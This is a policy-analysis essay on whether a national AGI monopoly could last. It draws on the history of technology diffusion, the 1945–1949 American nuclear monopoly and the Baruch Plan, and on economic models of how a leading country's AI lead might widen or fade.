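Adoption has become much faster. In the 2008 version, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and this held throughout the two centuries studied. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, studied 31 technologies, including more recent ones, and found that the lag fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

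An average of 45 years is a poor guide to how long a leader stays ahead of its closest rival, because it includes the poorest countries. Japan adopted twentieth-century technologies about as quickly as the United States. But most of these technologies were for sale, whereas a government could forbid its companies to sell AGI abroad.

Countries have also differed much more in how intensively they use a technology than in when they first get it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap seems to be narrowing for recent inventions. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by 4% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 17 years. It shrank three times as fast for technologies developed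 since 1925 as for older ones. A rival might therefore end an AGI monopoly quite quickly and still take years to use AGI as widely as the leader.

### What made leads last, and what AGI would change

Secrecy rarely protected a lead for long. Slater memorised the designs of the cotton machines and took them to America, and German yards knew about the all-big-gun battleship three years before Britain commissioned one. AGI would be easier to hide than a battleship, but a theft would be worth more. Stolen propeller designs were useless to the Soviet Union until it had the right machines, while a thief who copied an AGI's weights would have a working system and need only the computers to run it.

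Scarce skills did more to slow rivals, at least for complex weapons. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." If AI supplied the skills, a state without AGI would be even further behind at first, since the leader could put millions of artificial engineers to work on problems that took Lockheed decades. But those engineers' abilities would be in the model's weights, which are written down. Skills might therefore protect an AGI monopoly very well, but only until a rival obtained comparable weights and got the whole workforce at once.

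In 2019, Gilli and Gilli reasonably doubted that AI could replace human creativity and intuition in weapons design, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof makes that doubt seem dated. Their point about physical testing remains stronger, because artificial engineers would still need wind tunnels, test ranges and time to discover what fails.

The cost of entry would probably matter more if AGI made skills plentiful. Germany could match the *Dreadnought* because it already had Krupp's steelworks and could afford the ships. A country that had an AGI's weights but few advanced chips could run only a few copies, while the leader ran millions. The AGI could help that country design chip factories and power stations, but the country would still have to build them.

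Institutions explain much of the difference between China and Japan in the nineteenth century. Both faced Western warships and bought modern ones, but after 1868 Japan also rebuilt its government, schools and army. Most of its navy's ships were still British-built in 1905, but by the 1920s Japan was building warships as good as anyone's. AGI could give a backward state excellent advice and competent administrators, but it could not make rulers accept changes that threatened their position. Even a technically advanced state can ignore good information for political reasons, as Tirpitz's navy shows. A rival with weak institutions would therefore probably stay behind for longer, even with AGI.

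AGI might differ most from earlier technologies in how a leader can reinvest its gains. Britain's industrial profits did not keep it ahead. Its investors put much of their money into other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, and although British factories made better machines, people still had to invent the next generation at human speed. A state with AGI might set off an intelligence explosion, and its lead could then widen in the time Germany took to catch up with the *Dreadnought*. But if research gets harder as quickly as AI gets better at it, the leader would slow down and its rivals would have time to catch up, as Britain's did.

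## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. This is the closest historical case to an AGI monopoly, because no other country could buy an atomic bomb during those four years, whereas any country with enough money could buy a dreadnought or a Maxim gun. Some American officials wanted to give up the monopoly and others wanted to go to war to keep it, but the government did neither.

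### How strong the monopoly was

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994) gives the official number of bombs for each year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but in both the stockpile stays very small until 1948.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total explosive power in megatons (Department of Energy) |
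|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

By the official count, the United States built 123 bombs in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Few Americans knew how small the arsenal had been. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, complained that only a few insiders knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947, and someone present, quoted in *The Sandia Pioneers* (Abrahamson, 2002), recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

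The bombs were not ready to use, either. Scientists had needed about a week to assemble a "Fat Man", the type that destroyed Nagasaki, and by 1946 many of them were returning to civilian jobs. Nobody could assemble one long in advance, because the batteries needed recharging after three days and heat from the plutonium core would soften the surrounding explosive within hours. The army set up its own assembly unit in August 1946. In November 1947 a team finally rehearsed the whole job, flying the parts of six bombs from New Mexico to Utah and assembling them there. In a war, teams would have had to do this overseas, because the B-29 bomber could not fly from the American mainland to Soviet targets and back. Only 65 B-29s were ever modified to carry atomic bombs, according to Air & Space's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*.

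In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb programme, replied in *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945) that this was excessive. But Abrahamson reports that two years later the estimated number of bombs needed to defeat the Soviet Union was about 400.

Even a much larger attack than the United States could have made in 1947 might not have won a war. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff on a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. Assuming that every bomb reached its target, they estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. Even then, they did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and they thought most of the population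 would become more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, although fuel shortages would weaken them later. The officers still wanted as many bombs as possible, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly.

The monopoly therefore fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. The United States could have destroyed many Soviet cities, but it would probably have lost most of Western Europe, at least at first.

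### Eastern Europe, Iran and Berlin

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating about Eastern Europe. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing important. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Byrnes adopted a more cooperative policy after realising that the bomb was not helping him negotiate. By the end of 1948, communists had taken full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

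Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946 but left by May. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also complained to the United Nations and offered the Soviet Union an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later refused to approve. Either the complaint or the offer may have influenced the Soviet withdrawal more than the bomb did.

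The Berlin blockade is better evidence of atomic leverage. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the city's western sectors. Truman supplied them by air and sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. The press treated these as atomic bombers, although they could not carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Many American officials concluded that a show of atomic strength had worked. The deployment may have made Stalin more careful, but the monopoly had not stopped him from starting the blockade, and the success of the airlift gave him a separate reason to end it.

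Historians disagree about how much the bomb mattered. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders used it against Japan largely to make the Soviet Union more manageable in Europe. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, later called the record of atomic diplomacy "unimpressive". David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), suggests that the monopoly made Stalin more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he thought concessions would look weak and invite more pressure. Holloway's interpretation fits these cases best, since it explains both Molotov's stubbornness in London and Soviet restraint over Berlin. A state facing an AGI monopoly might likewise avoid a fight but refuse to negotiate seriously until it had AGI too.

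### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the committee thought inspections alone would not be enough. If only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would obviously be breaking the agreement. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

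Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto for the great powers. The system would come into force in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once effective controls and punishments were in place.

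Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the great powers would keep their vetoes.

The two governments could not agree on who would take the first risk. Baruch wanted an early survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to give up both immediately. The United States could then have withdrawn, still holding its bombs and knowing far more about what to target. Under Gromyko's plan, however, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether a secret Soviet programme was continuing. Each side had a commitment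 problem, and any monitoring strict enough to reassure Washington would have seemed extremely dangerous to Moscow.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that November, after a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. But Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build his own bomb. In December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin had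 understood that Truman would not give up his.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. A government offering to share control of AGI would face the same problem of sequence, and would bargain from a stronger position if it made the offer before it had a monopoly.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that the bomb had destroyed the equilibrium between the powers and demanded one as quickly as possible. Spies helped them a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Fat Man bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The intelligence officers were "conveyor belts", in the words of a Wilson Center article, and only Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, and a few colleagues could judge how useful the material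 was.

The American government also gave away useful information. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. The first edition mentioned an unexpected reaction that had poisoned the reactors at Hanford. Groves removed the passage from the second edition, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that Soviet officials noticed the omission.

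Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. Even with stolen designs, it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and one historian thinks its programme cost more than the American one.

American intelligence analysts expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. Steury (2005) traces their forecasts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most likely and mid-1950 the earliest possible date. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

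The analysts' biggest mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's supply of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it, and prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium of its own. But it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals, and it managed with ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium. Good evidence of a larger supply came from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to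 use it all.

Those who expected a long monopoly estimated Soviet progress from the pace of the American programme, although Soviet scientists had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Contempt for Soviet industry also made a long monopoly easier to believe in. In 1948 Groves compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had been much more accurate in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

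A government trying to protect an AGI monopoly by restricting chips could make a similar mistake, since a rival might use more chips of lower quality. Overconfidence may also have helped keep the peace in the 1940s, because a government that expected its monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to start a war in 1948.

### The argument for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use the bomb, or threaten to, before the Soviet Union could get one. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Winston Churchill, then out of office, argued in 1948 that the West should press for a settlement while it alone had the bomb.

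The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most famous and most disputed case. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States form a confederation, invite the Soviet Union to join, and treat a refusal as possible grounds for war. In a November 1948 speech he described three options: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a later war, or submission. Newspapers reported that he favoured preventive war, which he denied. In 1953 he called the story a communist invention, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said it was entirely true that he had supported such a war. The philosopher Ray Perkins argues that Russell advocated only a conditional threat, hoping Stalin would give in. This seems right for most of what Russell wrote. But Russell also told the BBC that nobody should make such a threat unless prepared to carry it out, so the distinction would not have reassured Soviet leaders.

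Calls for preventive war became more conspicuous in 1950, after the Soviet test, when the United States was still far ahead. Navy secretary Francis Matthews said publicly in August that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

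That April, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, had examined the idea in more detail. One argument for war was that the free world might be unable to mobilise without it. *NSC 68* called this argument "powerful" in the light of history but rejected it. The review expected that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. A long war would then devastate Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect. The review also warned that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. It made an exception for striking first if a Soviet attack was already on its way. It acknowledged that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into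 agreements.

This partly supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one, since the people who argued for attacking were mainly on the side with the bomb. But the monopolist in the earlier worked example had a 90% chance of winning, whereas American planners expected a long war with an uncertain result. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a monopolist would do if it expected a quick victory.

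### Trachtenberg's "wasting asset"

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) argues that interest in preventive war was more widespread in the American government than historians had assumed, and that changes in the military balance strongly affected how much risk the government took. The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but American leaders worried more about what would happen once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to devastate the United States. *NSC 68* said the Soviet Union might reach that point by 1954 and recommended a rapid military build-up to postpone it.

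In Trachtenberg's account, the United States was most cautious soon after the Soviet test, when it had barely begun to rearm. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, Washington avoided widening the war partly because it thought it was unready for a general one. By 1953 it had 1,169 nuclear weapons and much larger conventional forces, and President Eisenhower was more willing to consider escalation. That September, he wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His administration had formally rejected preventive war by early 1955.

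The United States was therefore much more capable of defeating the Soviet Union after its monopoly ended than during it. If AGI followed the same course, the temptation to attack might be greatest after a rival had AGI but before the rival had made much military use of it.

### How AGI would differ from the bomb

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States did not use the bomb to conquer other countries, and the Soviet Union did not attack to stop it from making more. This is an encouraging precedent for a national monopoly on AGI. But the Soviet Union had no practical way of destroying American bomb plants, whereas China could try to sabotage American data centres. Soviet inaction is therefore only weak evidence that China would not act against an American AGI monopoly.

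The bomb was a poor tool of coercion partly because it was so destructive. Nobody believed that Truman would destroy Moscow over the composition of the Polish government. A state with AGI could apply much milder pressure, for example by disrupting a port's computers or cutting off another government's ministry from its AI models. It might also offer poor countries prosperity in return for loyalty. The United States could not use the bomb this way because the bomb had almost no economic use in the 1940s.

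AGI would probably also be less scarce than early atomic bombs. The United States had 13 bombs two years after Hiroshima, whereas a company that had trained AGI could run as many copies as its hardware allowed. Unlike atomic bombs, AGI could work on the problems that limited its own usefulness, although it would still depend on factories and tests. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons have little strategic value once a state is sure it can retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

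Other differences would make AGI less useful for coercion. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but a rival might not believe claims about an AGI running in a company's data centre. The holder could prove its power with a cyberattack, but this would help the rival find and repair the weakness it exploited. Stalin also had no nuclear weapons to answer an American threat and had to rely on his army's ability to overrun Western Europe. China and Russia could threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation, unless AGI could disable their nuclear forces.

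An AGI monopoly might also be shorter. Soviet scientists needed years of industrial work to use what Fuchs gave them, but stolen AGI weights could be useful much sooner. Knowledge about AI is also more widely shared than knowledge about the bomb was in 1945.

Conscience and the expectation of a long, terrible war both gave the United States reason to avoid preventive war, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to American restraint. AGI might weaken both reasons. A government that believed it could disarm its rival quickly and with little bloodshed would have no military objection to preventive war and little moral objection.

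## Economic models of when an AGI lead grows or fades

AGI might make the first country to have it grow faster than all others, whereas the atomic bomb did little for the American economy. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers an extreme case in which the leading country ends up producing more than 99% of the world's output. That country might then have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm. Davidson calls the argument speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

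### Why accelerating growth would widen a lead

If two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, their relative size never changes. One that is twice as large stays twice as large, whether both grow by 2% a year or by 20%. Growth in recent history has been roughly like this, with countries doubling their output about every 30 years.

Davidson thinks AGI could make the economic growth rate keep rising. At present a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI and robots it could. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. A larger economy would then grow faster in percentage terms than a smaller one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

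A simple equation for this kind of growth is dY/dt = 0.1Y², where Y is the size of an economy and dY/dt is how much it grows per year. Its percentage growth rate is therefore 10% when Y is 1 and 5% when Y is 0.5. Suppose two economies start at those sizes, so the larger is twice the size of the smaller. After five years their sizes are 2 and 0.67, a ratio of 3. After nine years they are 10 and 0.91, a ratio of 11, and the larger economy is growing by 100% a year while the smaller grows by only 9%. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in the tenth year, so something must slow its growth before then, but we can't use the equation to predict what will slow it or when.

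The smaller economy stays exactly ten years behind, since it takes ten years to reach the size at which the larger one started. As growth speeds up, that ten-year lag becomes a much bigger difference in size. Davidson gives a similar example, in which one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow by 3% a year, so the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both later double their output every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

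The lead widens this much only if growth keeps accelerating. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a scenario from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which full automation takes 20 years and raises growth from about 2% to 18% a year. The paper then holds growth at 18%. If a rival followed the same path five years later, the ratio of its economy to the leader's would fall by about half and then stay constant. The rival would lose serious power but would be far from economically irrelevant.

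Whether growth accelerates may depend on AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adapts a standard economic model of research, with AI systems as the researchers. Even if computing power barely grew, AI systems could become more efficient at an accelerating rate, because each gain would let the same chips do more research. In this model, progress accelerates if the extra research labour speeds it up more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

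### Trade, leaks and space

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow all the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time, the others could trade among themselves, and their combined economy would outgrow the American one. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could cut itself off from trade without being outgrown.

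Davidson thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that point, partly because Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, it would be about 72% of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. The precedent is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with only 8%. An alliance might have a better chance. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5% of world output, but they would lose that majority if Australia left.

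No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-manufacturing machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

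Davidson sees the spread of technology as a much more serious obstacle. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing how the model's performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they rent, or buy a robot and take it apart.

The leader's own companies might spread its technology even faster than spies would. AGI's cognitive work would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct German workers in German factories. Many of the new robots would therefore be built in Germany, where they would build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would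 make the country poorer in the short run and might drive customers to Chinese AI companies.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country "likely could outgrow the rest of the world", but only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power in that country might make the effort. An American-led alliance might too, by extending its export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, but its members would have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or AI-enforced commitments might reassure the members.

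Space could make a temporary lead permanent. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more resources than any country confined to Earth. Without resources from space, a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources before then, others could copy its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources. It is less clear that a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of them, particularly if its rivals anticipated the attempt.

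Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on frontier AI, $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and nine months to overtake the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month, but Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. Davidson considers this route unlikely but "surprisingly plausible", and later raised the estimate of its chances because the company's AI might have improved greatly by the time the company started building.

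### Whether a short head start could be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, considers Davidson's conclusion that the leader would have to try hard too cautious. In the comments on Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If the leader's technology was advancing a hundred times faster than normal, a product that took a rival a year to copy would be long obsolete by the time the copy was ready. Spies would also have less to steal, because AI systems would do the secret work and hardly any people would understand it.

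Kokotajlo thinks a head start of several years in an intelligence explosion would certainly let even a small country outgrow the rest of the world, and a head start of several months might. At the speed of progress in *AI 2027*, China or perhaps even Israel could do it with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, since an engineer with the finished product starts with more clues than its inventor had. This answer works if the engineer has AI nearly as capable as the inventor's. But Kokotajlo had in mind a leader whose rivals lacked such AI, which is closer to an AGI monopoly. Davidson then accepted that Germany, using Chinese AI that was six months behind, might be unable to catch up in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*.

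They still disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Davidson expects software improvements to run out eventually, which would give other countries a chance to roughly match the leader's AI. If the leader still needed many years to build its robots and factories, those countries could catch up during that time. Companies with scarce knowledge, such as ASML, could also refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with its rival. Kokotajlo expects the leader's factories to multiply so quickly that it would have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity by then. The dispute is largely about how fast machines can build more machines, and neither has much evidence.

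In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) had similarly argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument contained a serious mistake, because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

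The review compares two projects to identical cars that speed up one after the other on a ramp. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind, as happened with the two economies in the earlier example. This pattern requires each project to keep its ideas to itself. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas instead come from public research, its rival gets them too, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. This correction is less of a problem for Kokotajlo's later argument, because a country with an AGI monopoly might be making most of the world's discoveries itself and could keep them secret.

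*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's technology. In the model, how fast technology spreads determines how long the follower takes to catch up, while the leader stays ahead by moving quickly.

### Sytsma's model of a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model of two competing economies to find out when a lead keeps widening, including cases with no intelligence explosion. It tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its technology, in how widely it uses AI (deployment), and in the hardware it has to run AI on. Three equations describe how these gaps change, and a fourth gives the resulting gap in income:

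dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(0, Δz − Δh)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Δx, Δz, Δh | The leader's advantage in technology, deployment and hardware | Calculated |
| Δy, Δκ | The leader's advantage in income and in capital per person | Calculated |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary boosts to the leader's technology, deployment and hardware, per year | 0 to 1 each |
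| λx | How a technology gap changes by itself: it closes if λx is negative and widens if λx is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves through experience of using AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
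| μ | How much a higher income increases investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| α | The share of income that goes to the owners of capital | 0.3 |

The gaps are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the two economies are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If λx is −0.14, half of a technology gap closes in about five years when nothing else affects it. The "min" in the first equation means the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The "max" in the second means hardware limits deployment only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap.

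Deployment depends on how much human work AI replaces. If an economy has *a* AI agents per person and each does the work of η people, its labour supply is 1 + ηa times what it would be without AI, and z is the logarithm of 1 + ηa. With two agents per person, each doing the work of four people, the labour supply is nine times as large. Sytsma lets η vary from 1 to 16 because an agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week and might also be up to four times as efficient.

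Capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, can adjust quickly or slowly. If it adjusts quickly, investment immediately matches the leader's higher productivity, and the capital gap (Δκ) and income gap (Δy) both equal the sum of the technology and deployment gaps (Δx + Δz) while hardware is plentiful. If it adjusts slowly, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at a rate δ of 7 to 12% a year (dΔκ/dt = δ(Δy − Δκ)). With plentiful hardware, slow adjustment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop it if the technology and deployment gaps are widening.

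Sytsma calls the leader's position a decisive economic advantage when these feedbacks keep widening the gap and no feasible policy would let the follower restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes how the gap is changing, so the size of a lead does not determine whether it qualifies.

### When the lead widens

When hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative, each gap would close without the other. But a technology gap increases deployment and can sustain a deployment gap of ρΔx/|λz|. That deployment gap adds β times its size to the technology gap each year, while the spread of knowledge removes |λx|Δx. The lead therefore widens if βρ/|λz| is greater than |λx|, which is the same as βρ > λxλz.

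Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario sets β to 0.05, ρ to 0.1, and both λx and λz to −0.25. The product βρ is 0.005 and λxλz is 0.0625, so the lead closes. The "development flywheel" scenario sets both β and ρ to 0.9 and both λx and λz to −0.2. Here βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is 0.04, so the lead widens. This happens even though the follower copies quickly and an AI agent is only about as productive as a person, because the leader learns from using AI faster than its knowledge spreads.

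If λx is positive, the leader's better technology helps it improve that technology further, and the gap widens even if deployment contributes nothing. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as it can run, so ρ no longer matters much. The feedback instead goes through income. Better technology raises income, some of that income pays for more hardware, and the hardware lets the leader use more AI and learn from it. If capital adjusts quickly and λx is negative, the lead widens when βμ > λx(λh + μ). The table applies both conditions to three of Sytsma's scenarios.

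| Scenario | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: closes | 0.0005 against 0.06: closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: widens | 0.01 against 0.015: closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: widens | 0.09 against 0.02: widens |

In the "stable gap" scenario, the leader would pull away if hardware were plentiful, but a shortage slows its learning enough that the gap eventually closes, although Sytsma finds that it lasts at least 20 years. In the flywheel scenario, the leader's income pays for new hardware quickly enough to overcome the shortage. A chip shortage could therefore protect a follower from a leader that invests little but offer almost no protection from one that invests heavily.

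### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from the ranges above. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the two economies converged, and the percentage in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

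| Head start | Converged, fast capital | Converged, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

A longer head start barely changed the chance of convergence but made a hundredfold gap more likely. In the remaining runs, the lead was widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income averaged only about 30% more than the follower's. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages too, so the term can cover a gap that most governments would find tolerable.

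If two economies start equal, the leader has to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year to become a hundred times larger in 20 years. For comparison, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated that by 2045, economies where AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce would be growing at least 25 points faster than economies that used AI only as a tool. To fall a hundredfold behind, a follower would have to average a disadvantage of about that size over the full two decades.

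Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. In another 80, the leader reached the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in only two through the development flywheel. The flywheel's condition, that βρ exceeds λxλz, holds about 86% of the time if λx is negative and the other values come from Sytsma's ranges. But as the leader uses more AI, it usually runs short of hardware, and its investment in hardware then determines what happens.

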